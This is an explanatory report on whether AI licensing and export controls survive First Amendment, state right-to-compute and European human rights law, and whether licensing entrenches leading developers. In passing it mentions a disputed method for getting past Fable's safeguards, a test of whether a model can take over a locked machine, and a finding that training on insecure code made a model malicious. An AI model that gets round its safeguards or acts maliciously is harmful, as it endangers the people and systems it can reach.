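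In a second *Progressive* opinion that June, Warren still refused to lift the order. He held that the mistake at Los Alamos had not put the reports in the public domain, and he found the newspaper and magazine articles too vague to match Morland's. In September the *Press Connection*, a small newspaper in Madison, printed a letter that described the bomb, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* published the article in November, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

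The case is therefore a weak precedent, but it is still useful for AI because Warren asked what the article added to information people could already get. A court might ask the same about a model's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Anthropic's point that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable would be relevant evidence, though *The Progressive* made a similar argument and lost.

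### Film censors and parade permits

Several American states and cities once employed film censors. Maryland's board could reject any film that was obscene or that tended, in the board's judgment, to "debase or corrupt morals or incite to crimes." In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who owned a theater in Baltimore, tested the law by showing *Revenge at Daybreak*, a French film about the Irish revolution, without submitting it to the board. The state admitted that the film would have received a license, but a Maryland court still convicted him.

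In 1961, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a city may sometimes require theaters to submit films for review before showing them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court kept that rule but reversed Freedman's conviction because of the state censorship board's procedures. Justice William Brennan wrote that a censor's "business is to censor," so a censor is likely to care less about free expression than a court would. Maryland's record supported his view, since the state's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case. But in the one case with known dates, the first court took four months and the final decision took six. A theater owner with little money at stake in any one film would probably show another film instead of appealing.

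A censorship permit system therefore needs what lawyers call the *Freedman safeguards*:

- The censor has to prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either issue a license or go to court to stop the showing.
- Until a judge rules, any restraint may only preserve the status quo, and for as short a time as possible.
- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

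The Court did not fix a number of days, and suggested that a distributor might submit a film well before its opening so that the courts could finish in time. But in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), it rejected a Chicago ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days of administrative review before anyone went to court. Maryland kept its board by amending the law. According to a later U.S. Supreme Court opinion, the amended law promised a prompt court ruling and put the burden of proof on the board at every stage. The board lasted until 1981.

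Quick procedures don't help much if an official can refuse for any reason. In 1963 the civil-rights leader Fred Shuttlesworth led a march in Birmingham, Alabama, without a permit. The city's ordinance let officials refuse one whenever they thought "public welfare," "decency," "morals" or even "convenience" required it. In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that a permit law must give officials "narrow, objective, and definite standards" and that people may ignore one that doesn't. The Court treated injunctions differently. In 1967 it had upheld the punishment of other leaders of the Birmingham marches, including Martin Luther King Jr., because they had defied a judge's order instead of challenging it in court.

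In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), an Ohio city required permits for newspaper racks on its sidewalks and let the mayor set any terms he considered "necessary and reasonable." A newspaper sued without applying for a permit, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor. The justices worried that a paper might soften its coverage of the mayor to keep its racks, and that no court could detect this afterward. De facto licensing of AI raises the same worry, since nobody outside a company can tell whether the company trained a model to treat the President more favorably. But the Court also said that a newspaper could not use this argument against every law that affects it, such as a rule on building permits. A license to build a data center, or perhaps to train a model, may be closer to a building permit than to a newspaper rack permit.

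In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court exempted some permit systems from the *Freedman* safeguards. Chicago required a permit for park events of more than 50 people. Officials had 28 days to decide and could refuse on only thirteen grounds, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. A group that wanted to legalize marijuana sued after officials refused it a permit, and the Court unanimously upheld the ordinance. None of the thirteen grounds concerned what a group wanted to say, so the city did not have to go to court or prove its case there. The ordinance still needed adequate standards and effective court review, because an official with too much discretion might use even a neutral rule to favor some speakers.

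### Is a safety test about content?

Whether an AI license needs the *Freedman* safeguards may therefore depend on whether its tests are content-neutral. Safety tests are hard to classify because regulators use them to prevent conduct, such as breaking into computers or spreading disease, but a language model mostly produces text, which an examiner usually has to read.

Suppose Larkspur's model faces two tests. In the first, examiners connect it to a practice network and see whether it can take over a locked machine. They can grade this test by checking who controls the machine at the end, without reading anything the model writes. In the second, they ask the model how to make a virus more contagious, and biologists score its answers. A rule that blocks the model for a high score in biology depends on the subject and quality of what it writes, which looks like a rule about content even if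 nobody objects to the model's opinions.

Recent Supreme Court cases support both sides. *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) held that a law singling out a subject faces strict scrutiny even if the government's motive is innocent. In 2022 the Court held that a rule about billboards was not content-based merely because an official had to read a sign to apply it. The biology test seems closer to the law in *Reed* because the answer's subject is the reason for the restriction.

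Mark and Scher think safety tests mainly target conduct, unlike the political censorship in DeepSeek's chatbot, but they still expect AI licensing to include some content-based rules. They also raise the problem of side effects. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious on unrelated subjects, and other training can give a model a political slant. If Larkspur had to retrain its model to pass a weapons test, the model's other answers might change unintentionally. A court would probably not treat this as censorship, but it would be more suspicious if officials kept requiring changes they knew would have a political effect.

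### Could approval regulation survive in court?

Mark and Scher are fairly optimistic about approval regulation and much less hopeful about classifying AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Their paper also appears on the institute's site as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), with a note that it is only a starting point.

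Mark and Scher expect courts to treat approval regulation as an administrative restraint, which can be lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and if the government must justify any refusal. If judges considered the tests content-neutral, the government would need to show only an important interest, and preventing catastrophes would surely qualify. They support this with cases in which courts have upheld controls on software because of what it does. In 2008, for example, a trial judge refused to dismiss charges against an engineer for illegally exporting nuclear-reactor simulation software, despite the engineer's argument that code is speech.

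Classifying AI research would be harder to defend. If Congress made certain AI discoveries born secret, the government would sometimes have to ask judges to stop scientists from publishing, and Mark and Scher think it would then have to meet Stewart's test. The hydrogen bomb's power was well known in 1979, but the worst AI dangers have not been demonstrated in the same way. Academic research also has a strong claim to protection.

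Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) as a precedent for content-based safety tests. An American group wanted to teach two designated terrorist organizations, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers, how to resolve disputes peacefully. Congress had made it a crime to give such organizations "material support," including training. The Supreme Court agreed that the law restricted speech in this case but upheld it by six votes to three. It reasoned that even peaceful help could free up an organization's resources for violence, and did not require the government to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher argue that an open-weight model could similarly give dangerous groups expertise they would otherwise have to buy or develop.

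*Holder* supports them on how much the government has to prove about future harm, but it is a poor match in other ways. The Court stressed that the law covered only speech made in coordination with a foreign terrorist group and left people free to speak independently, even in the group's favor. If Larkspur posted its weights for everyone, it would not be coordinating with anybody. The law in *Holder* was also a criminal statute, so nobody had to ask an official for permission before speaking.

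A bigger difficulty is who bears the burden of proof. Mark and Scher define approval regulation as a system in which companies "must demonstrate safety," but they rely on safeguards that require the government to justify a refusal. These requirements are partly compatible. The law could require Larkspur to hand over its test results, as theaters had to hand over films, and then require the agency to prove to a judge that the model was too dangerous. But if the evidence was unclear, the model would be released, whereas advocates of approval regulation usually want it withheld in that case.

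It is also unclear what the government would have to prove. Maryland's censors had to show that a film was obscene, and obscenity has no constitutional protection. The Supreme Court has never recognized a similar unprotected category for dangerous AI capabilities. An agency could follow every *Freedman* procedure and still lose because it lacked a sufficient reason to suppress protected speech. If the agency permanently refused to let Larkspur publish its weights, a judge might treat the refusal much like the injunctions in *Near* and the Pentagon Papers case and require evidence nearly as strong as in those cases.

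Mark and Scher complain that federal rules take too long to write. White House review of a draft can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final version another 90. A separate approval to collect information from companies can take 208 days. They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this. *Freedman* limits how long officials may take to decide an application, but not how long they may take to write rules, so slow rulemaking doesn't in itself violate *Freedman*. But an agency that kept rewriting its tests without public comment might struggle to show that its standards were narrow and definite, and companies would have less warning of what they had to prove.

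These problems would matter less for a content-neutral test, since under *Thomas* the government would not have to provide the hardest safeguards. The leading opinion in a 1990 Supreme Court case on a Dallas license for sex-related businesses took a middle course. It required prompt decisions and prompt court review but did not make the city sue or carry the burden of proof, on the grounds that an owner whose whole business depends on a license has good reason to go to court. Larkspur has good reason too, since it has far more at stake than a theater owner with one film. But a company that will need approval for its next model may not want to sue the agency over this one.

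Mark and Scher are probably right that approval regulation would have a better chance than a ban on publishing AI research. Their argument is more persuasive for closed models and narrow tests of what a model can do to other machines than for tests of written answers or a final refusal to allow open weights.

### Testing the June 12 letter

No court has ruled on whether the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic violated the First Amendment. If a court had assumed that the amendment applied, the government could have made two arguments. The first is that the letter restricted foreigners, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations abroad have no First Amendment rights. But the letter also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, who do have those rights, and in practice it cut off Americans too. The second and better argument is that export controls are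 content-neutral, as Judge Richey held in Philip Karn's case. Under *Thomas*, Commerce might then not have needed the *Freedman* safeguards, but it would still have needed clear standards and effective court review.

The letter seems to fail on standards. As the Harvard Law Review points out, Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses but did not explain which of these uses the models made possible. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds at least a plausible legal framework for the controls but still calls the letter "standardless." Two weeks later, when Lutnick restored access for some customers, he wrote that Commerce had weighed "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place. According to Axios, he mentioned new commitments by Anthropic on standards and releases but did not elaborate. A person close to the company told the Miami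 Herald that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Amazon's report may have given officials a good reason to change their minds, but there was no public rule that anyone could use to check either decision.

The rules on timing give a mixed result. The controls lasted only 18 days, well under the 50 to 57 that the Supreme Court found too long for films. But *Freedman* requires a deadline that the speaker can count on, and nothing guaranteed Anthropic an answer in 18 days. The ordinary rules for export licenses allow 90 days, and longer if the application goes to the President. *Freedman* also allows a restraint before a court ruling only to preserve the status quo. Holding back a film that has not opened does that, but the letter changed the status quo because Fable had already been available to the public for three days.

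Court review was available but weak. *Freedman* would have required Commerce to issue a license or go to court, and Commerce did neither. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the main statute under which people challenge federal agencies, although challengers can still argue that an agency violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. According to the Harvard Law Review, Legion LegalTech argued in its suit that the models are "informational materials," which Congress has shielded from some emergency trade controls to protect the free flow of information. Lutnick withdrew the controls before the suit could show how quickly the court would act.

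The burden of proof fell on Anthropic. Commerce did not have to show a judge that Fable was dangerous. The two sides disagreed about basic facts. Sacks said publicly that the method for getting around Fable's safeguards could make a cyberweapon work, while Anthropic said the method had revealed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about. A hearing before a judge would have been a sensible way to settle the dispute, but Anthropic had to persuade the same department that had imposed the controls.

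Secrecy and urgency do not fully explain why there was no hearing in 2026. In 1979 the government also feared an irreversible disaster and had secret evidence, yet it sued *The Progressive* on March 8 and got a temporary order the next day. Warren later heard arguments in a closed courtroom. Commerce might have found it harder to get a court order, because Congress has never passed an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI. A judge might well have asked what law allowed the court to order Anthropic to shut off its models.

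## Do right-to-compute laws and human rights treaties limit AI licensing?

If Larkspur lost its First Amendment case, it might still be able to rely on other law. In 2025 Montana became the first state to create a legal right to use computers, and supporters have promoted similar bills elsewhere. Outside the United States, human rights treaties protect expression and science and require governments to justify limits on either.

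### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Act on April 16, 2025. Its sponsor, State Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had previously gotten a law passed to protect people who mine Bitcoin. Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* traces the movement to even earlier campaigns for access to encryption.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) defines "computational resources" broadly, as any tools, systems or infrastructure that help people compute or handle data, whether "digital, analog, existing, or some other form." This covers data centers, phones and algorithms. The government may restrict private ownership or lawful use of them only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." This standard is strict scrutiny, which American courts usually reserve for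 rights such as free speech.

A compelling interest must also be one that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples: making sure operators of AI-controlled infrastructure write risk policies, stopping fraud, protecting people from deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centers. Other interests can qualify.

The Act imposes only one duty on users of AI. If an AI system that makes important decisions even partly controls a critical facility, whoever deploys it must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognized standard. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) counts 22 categories of facility, including power plants and water systems. The original bill also required operators to be able to disable the AI and return control to people within a reasonable time, but legislators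 removed that requirement. The final version lets operators write the policy after the system is running. It also exempts software that answers questions in ordinary language if the terms of use forbid unlawful content, so a chatbot that advises a power plant's engineers might not need a policy.

### Would a state training license survive?

Suppose Larkspur wants to train its model in Billings, and a Montana agency adopts a rule requiring a license to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Act's definition of "government actions" includes rules, tests and permits, so it covers this rule. Montana might reply that the Act protects only lawful uses, and that unlicensed training is now unlawful. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would exempt any ban from the Act.

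The state has a better argument, which relies on an ambiguous phrase in the Act. The Act limits restrictions on computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression." This could mean that every such restriction infringes those rights, or that Larkspur must first prove an infringement. On the second reading, the Act adds little to the protections already in the Montana constitution.

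If the full test applied, preventing an attack with a biological weapon would surely be a compelling interest, although it isn't among the four examples. Montana would find it much harder to prove that the license was necessary, because it would have to explain why milder rules, such as tests before release or strict security for the weights, would not be enough. Larkspur could also train the same model in Wyoming, and Montanans would be no safer. So the license would probably fail. A rule against publishing the weights of a model that had already failed a weapons test would have a better chance, though people in Montana could still download them if Larkspur published them from another state.

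The answer changes if the legislature creates the license. The Act covers every branch of state government, but it is an ordinary statute, and a later statute can override it. Larkspur would then have to argue that the state constitution itself protects computing. The legislature declared in the Act that the constitution does, but the courts make the final decision on what it means.

None of this would help Larkspur against the federal government. The Act applies only to state and local bodies, and under one section it has no effect on federal law. A state law could hardly do otherwise, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter would have applied equally to Anthropic even if the company had kept all its servers in Montana.

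### New Hampshire and other states

New Hampshire considered a stronger measure, a constitutional amendment that would also have bound the legislature. It provided that individuals' right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed," according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2025). Its sponsor, Representative Keith Ammon, compared the right to freedom of the press and the right to bear arms. A House committee voted 17 to 0 against the amendment in November 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *CACR 6* (2025), and the full House rejected it on January 7, 2026.

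Ammon's ordinary bill, which resembled Montana's, got further. The House passed it in March 2026, but the Senate referred it for study in May, according to New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026). Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) lists 96 public submissions against the bill and 11 in favor.

Legislators in several other states have taken up similar proposals:

- In Ohio, a House committee approved a bill in June 2026, but the full House had not passed it by August. Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would stop state agencies and local governments from imposing a "permit requirement" on the lawful development or use of AI unless it passed a test like Montana's. The bill expressly exempts the legislature.
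- Arizona enacted a narrower law in 2025. Under Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2342* (2025), a city may not restrict a person's lawful use of computing power at home, which includes running AI.
- Legislators in South Carolina and Virginia introduced bills in January 2026. The South Carolina bill was still in committee in March.
- An Idaho measure failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*.

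### The arguments over a right to compute

Supporters of right-to-compute laws regard a computer as an aid to thought. In the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), Taylor Barkley describes it as an amplifier of human thinking, like the abacus and the slide rule. Barkley argues that people increasingly need computing power to participate fully in economic, civic and intellectual life, so a government that rations it can decide who participates.

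Computing can also be a means of expression. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* gives the example of *Unsupervised*, an AI-generated work by the artist Refik Anadol at New York's Museum of Modern Art. Artists and writers could object that a government cap on model size restricted their work, since such models largely produce text, images and music. But the article also points out that the software steering a driverless car expresses nothing. Montana's Act gives expressive and non-expressive computing the same protection, which makes it harder to justify as a defense of free thought.

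Supporters also want to shift the burden of proof from developers to the government. Adam Thierer, who with Neil Chilson criticized the June letter, told Pluribus News that under a right to compute, innovators are "innocent until proven guilty." A license requirement instead makes developers prove their case before they can proceed. Thierer (2026), in *Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392*, adds an economic argument: the United States has 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies, while Europe, with its heavier regulation, has two. Europe also differs in its capital markets and languages, so regulation may explain only part of the gap.

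Critics reply that these laws address an abuse that hasn't happened. Barkley and Chinault, both of the Abundance Institute, imagine a family whose home server is too powerful to run without official approval. They cite SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, as a step in that direction, but concede that its thresholds were meant to reach only the largest developers. President Biden's order required reports but not permission. Barkley and Chinault answer that lawmakers should state an implied right clearly once regulators begin to target a new technology. The June 2026 controls were a real case of a government cutting people off from AI, but they were federal, so no state right to compute could have stopped them.

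Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, a group that defends local governments' powers, thinks the bills serve technology companies that want to avoid dealing with many different local rules. Zellers told Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) that no right is absolute and that a city may have good reasons to restrict AI, such as protecting children or stopping scams aimed at the elderly. Critics also point to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for states. Gizmodo notes that Montana's law is nearly identical to ALEC's model. ALEC probably copied Montana, since it adopted the model in August 2025, four months after Montana's law. Pluribus News reports that the Montana bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in the state.

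The critics are right that Larkspur would gain more from such a law than a hobbyist would, because it has data centers to protect and lawyers who can sue. The laws also shift power within a state by restraining mainly agencies and cities, since a legislature can override its own statute. Ohio's exemption makes this explicit.

### The European Convention on Human Rights

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. Unlike the First Amendment, it expressly lets states license "broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises." The list does not include AI or newspapers. Even for the listed media, the European Court of Human Rights requires licensing decisions to satisfy the rest of the article. In 1993 the court held that Austria had violated Article 10 by giving its public broadcaster a monopoly.

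But a government that wanted to license AI would not need the broadcasting clause, because Article 10 also allows "formalities, conditions, restrictions or penalties" on any kind of expression if they meet three requirements. The law must set them out clearly enough for people to foresee how it will apply. They must serve a listed aim, such as national security or public safety. And they must be "necessary in a democratic society," which judges decide mainly by asking whether they are proportionate.

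Courts applying a proportionality test usually ask whether the restriction helps achieve its aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden on the people it restricts. American courts applying strict scrutiny also look for milder measures, but they start with a heavy presumption against the government. European judges weigh the interests more openly and often give national authorities some leeway.

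The court applied this approach to prior restraints in *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991). The British government had obtained orders barring two newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a memoir by a former intelligence officer. The court held that the Convention allows prior restraints but that they need "the most careful scrutiny." By a narrow majority, it accepted the orders for the period before the book came out. It unanimously held that they violated Article 10 once the book was on sale in the United States, because the information was no longer secret. A court that followed this reasoning would probably take a model's marginal risk more seriously than Judge Warren took the article's in the *Progressive* case, where the secret was also getting out.

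Americans cannot rely on the Convention, since the United States is not a party. The closest treaty it has ratified is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also requires restrictions on expression to be necessary. However, the Senate declared that the Covenant's main provisions are not enforceable in American courts without further legislation. The American Convention on Human Rights is stricter than either treaty, because it forbids nearly all prior censorship and relies on liability after publication. President Carter signed it in 1977, but the Senate never approved it.

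### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can test a model and, where "necessary and appropriate," ask its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Although the Commission can block a model this way, the Act does not create a licensing system, because it does not require approval before release.

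The Commission must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects expression much as Article 10 does. The Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, and any limit on that freedom must be proportionate too. A European court could therefore review a withdrawal without first deciding whether a model is speech, a question that divides American lawyers. The court would probably apply a stricter test if it thought the withdrawal restricted expression.

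Suppose the Commission's testers find that Larkspur's closed model can take control of a power grid, and the Commission asks Larkspur to withdraw the model from Europe. Protecting the grid is a legitimate aim. Withdrawal would help because Larkspur can switch off European accounts, though attackers might still reach the model from elsewhere. Withdrawal would achieve much less for an open-weight model.

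The Commission would have more trouble showing that no milder measure would work. Larkspur might offer to block hacking requests with a filter or limit the risky features to vetted users, and the AI Act lets the Commission discuss such fixes with a provider before demanding anything. Anthropic's new filter in June took less than three weeks. If Larkspur could make a reliable fix that quickly, a long withdrawal would be hard to defend, although a short one during that work might be reasonable.

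Finally, the court would weigh the model's danger against the harm that withdrawing it would do to Larkspur and its users. In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld a ban on broadcasts by RT France, a Russian state-funded channel, partly because the ban was temporary and reversible. A temporary withdrawal of Larkspur's model, based on test results that the company's lawyers could challenge, would have a good chance of being upheld for the same reason. A permanent withdrawal would need much stronger evidence.

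The AI Act's wording could still cause problems. The Commission must have a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before it asks for safety fixes, but the clause on withdrawal does not repeat that condition. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for a fix. "Systemic risk" also includes harm to "society as a whole," which could cover political effects as well as attacks on a power grid. The Commission would have a much weaker case for withdrawing a model because of the model's influence on public opinion.

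### The right to share in scientific progress

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives everyone a right to enjoy "the benefits of scientific progress and its applications" and requires governments to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the treaty explained that people have a right to take part in science as well as to use its products. An academic could therefore object to a licensing law that shut them out of AI research, even if the law left every commercial chatbot available.

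Advocates of licensing can cite the same treaty. It lets governments limit the right by law to promote the general welfare, if the limits are compatible with the nature of the right. The committee also endorses precaution where science might cause unacceptable harm and the evidence is still uncertain, though it warns against using precaution to block beneficial research.

The United States signed the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in 1977 but never ratified it, so the covenant would not stop Congress from licensing AI. In countries that have ratified it, researchers have a better argument under the covenant against a whitelist than against a license for the largest training runs, because very few universities could afford those runs anyway.

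## Does licensing entrench the companies already ahead?

A licensing law could survive every court challenge and still be unfair if only the companies already ahead could realistically get a license. Critics object that licensing would deny everyone else an equal chance to build powerful AI. Federal statutes currently leave everyone in the United States equally free to train a model of any size, but hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model. Licensing would end that equal legal freedom, and critics expect it to make the practical inequality worse as well.

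### Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early and influential version of this objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). The essay began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues. Howard writes that if AI's abilities soon level off, licensing would be unnecessary but tolerable. He is concerned with the case in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history.

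Howard argues that a language model, like a computer or a pen, can be used for almost any purpose. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so a regulator who insists on a guarantee can let the public have only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, and not the model itself. An open-weight model could never pass, even if its developer had trained it exactly like an approved closed one, because users could retrain it for anything.

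People inside the licensed companies would still have the full model. They could retrain it, study how it works, and use it to build the next model faster than outsiders could, so the gap would grow with each generation. Howard expects people who want power to respond by stealing the weights, bribing someone who has them, or spending the roughly $100 million that he thought a leading model cost to train in 2023. Others would seek senior jobs at the licensed companies or at the agency that licenses them. Howard calls the licensing board "potentially the most powerful group in the world," and people would want to control it because it would decide who could build the technology.

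Howard's argument is weakest on guarantees. Most licensing proposals ask for evidence that a model is unlikely to cause a few specific disasters, which is much easier to provide than proof that nobody can misuse it. Howard also argues both that licensing would restrict access to AI and that nobody can stop the weights from leaking. These claims are compatible if the leaks mostly reach rich or ruthless people, as he expects. But he also thinks any large corporation could afford to train its own model, which makes it less clear that a handful of companies would dominate.

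His point about insiders has held up better, although it does not depend on a license. Anthropic itself decided in April 2026 to keep Mythos Preview from the public while selected partners used it. A rival can end that kind of advantage by releasing a model that is as good, but under licensing it may have to wait for permission.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a related case at about the same time in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They accept that the market is already concentrated, but think licensing would make it more so. They worry that if thousands of products depend on a few companies' models, a security flaw in one model could expose every product built on it. If many employers screened résumés with the same model, they might all reject an applicant it scored badly.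 A few companies would also set the limits of what people can discuss with a chatbot, and might influence their opinions.

Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, thinks licenses by nature entrench the companies already ahead. He wrote for Brookings that a license is "an act of exclusion" and that an AI license would be a "golden ticket" for the largest developers. In his experience, broadcasters and phone companies gained economic power from their licenses and then used it to gain political power.

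Licensing AI differs from licensing broadcasters because AI models are not scarce the way frequencies are. An AI agency could license every developer that passed its tests, as states do with drivers. Such a license would protect established companies only indirectly, through the cost of complying, their influence over the regulator, or a ban on open weights.

### The cost of complying

External tests, security audits and lawyers can cost a small company about as much as a large one. Suppose Larkspur competes with a much larger imaginary company, Bellwether, and each spends $30 million a year to get and keep a license. The figures in this example are invented.

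| Invented figures, per year | Larkspur | Bellwether |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI | $600 million | $30 billion |
| Profit before licensing costs | $60 million | $3 billion |
| Licensing costs | $30 million | $30 million |
| Licensing costs as a share of revenue | 5 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Licensing costs as a share of profit | 50 percent | 1 percent |

Bellwether would probably seek approval for more models than Larkspur. But Bellwether would have to license 50 models a year at $30 million each before the cost took as large a share of its revenue as it would of Larkspur's. Waiting for approval could hurt Larkspur even more than the fees, because Bellwether has other products to sell in the meantime.

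Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that licensing would entrench Anthropic and OpenAI, which can absorb the costs of approval more easily than startups can. Lyons adds that companies would have to standardize their products to meet the same requirements, which would leave them fewer ways to compete.

Some of the best measurements of this effect come from medical devices, which the FDA sorts into three classes. A Class III device generally needs full approval supported by clinical evidence, which costs $75 million on average, according to a 2010 survey of mostly young firms. A Class II device usually needs a simpler clearance costing about $24 million. For most Class I devices, the company only has to register its facility. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of device that the FDA had moved to a lower class with similar types it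 had not moved.

When the FDA moved types of medical devices from Class III to Class II, entry by companies that had never submitted a device before rose by 600 percent. Moving devices from Class II to Class I raised such entry by 72 percent, and the price of outpatient procedures using those devices fell by 32 percent. Innovation increased most among smaller companies with little experience of the regulator. This is strong evidence that approval costs keep newcomers out. But Class II devices typically still need clearance, so the largest increase in entry came from loosening the approval requirements rather than removing them.

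The safety results are harder to apply to AI. Serious injuries and malfunctions did not rise significantly after either change. They fell after devices moved to Class I, partly because manufacturers lost a legal defense and had more reason to fear lawsuits. But these were established kinds of device, and Rogers warns that easing the rules while people are still discovering how a product fails can increase risk. A new frontier model seems much closer to that stage than a contact lens does.

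Rules can also discourage newcomers without requiring a license. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018 and lets developers launch apps without prior approval. Yet *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that it led about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to leave, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. The losses included apps that people would have wanted, since the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, although apps also became less intrusive. So replacing an AI license with a long list of duties might not help small developers much.

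An approval process can also put leaders at a disadvantage. The first company to bring a new kind of medical device to the FDA spends about 34 percent longer in approval than the next one, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*. The extra seven months or so could cost the pioneer more than 7 percent of the product's lifetime revenue. If AI licensing worked this way, Larkspur might benefit from letting Bellwether go first. But small device makers are less likely to be pioneers, so a company like Larkspur might always end up following.

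An official test could even help a newcomer, because customers have little other reason to trust a company they have never heard of. In work summarized by the London School of Economics, researchers studying heart stents found that stricter testing can create value by reducing uncertainty, though it also delays products and raises the cost of entry. A voluntary certificate might reassure customers nearly as well without keeping anyone out of the market.

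### Influence over the regulator

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. An old example is the Stationers' Company, which enforced England's press licensing and profited from it. An AI agency would be at particular risk because the leading developers employ many of the experts and hold most of the information the agency would need. Howard expects officials who do not understand AI to defer to the industry.

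Kapoor and Narayanan describe AI companies' lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture already under way. They predict that license holders would dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. Lyons recalls the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities had often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition." But Lyons does not doubt that Sam Altman was sincere about safety when he asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and a company can sincerely support a rule that it also profits from.

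Events since then do not fit the simple claim that the leading companies want licensing and get it. Altman had backed away from licensing by 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who both run large AI developers, spoke to President Trump before he called off the May 2026 order on vetting models. The June restrictions then fell on Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that licensing supposedly protects.

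But these events also show how much access the largest companies have. A startup founder usually cannot call the president about a draft order, and a startup might not have survived the weeks Anthropic spent negotiating the return of its models. Capture may therefore be a greater danger under de facto licensing, where companies bargain in private, than under a statute with published tests.

### Bans on open weights

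A ban on open weights would affect companies that never train a large model. A three-person startup can download a free model today, adapt it to read legal contracts, and run it without paying Bellwether or sending Bellwether its clients' documents. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* praised open models for this reason and because academic research often depends on access to the weights. Under a ban, the startup would have to rent a new model from a competitor or keep using an old one.

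The trade-off gets harder as open models catch up with closed ones, because a ban would remove more competition but might also prevent more danger. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that open models are rapidly closing the gap, which gives more people access to powerful tools but also means that developers are releasing stronger models they cannot recall.

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which even skeptics rated about level with the best public models from early in the year. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) says that banning such models would give a few American companies "a legally protected moat." The White House said Moonshot had built K3 by training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable. If so, some of the competition from open models depends on the closed models they compete with.

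Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argues that open models discourage companies from investing in better ones. Stout answers with Linux, a free operating system that copied many functions of Windows and became the foundation for Android phones and much of cloud computing. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also points out that open-source software supports most of the internet. NVIDIA sells the chips that AI models run on, so it gains when more people run their own models. The Linux comparison also has a weakness, because volunteers could write an operating system on ordinary computers but cannot train a frontier model on them.

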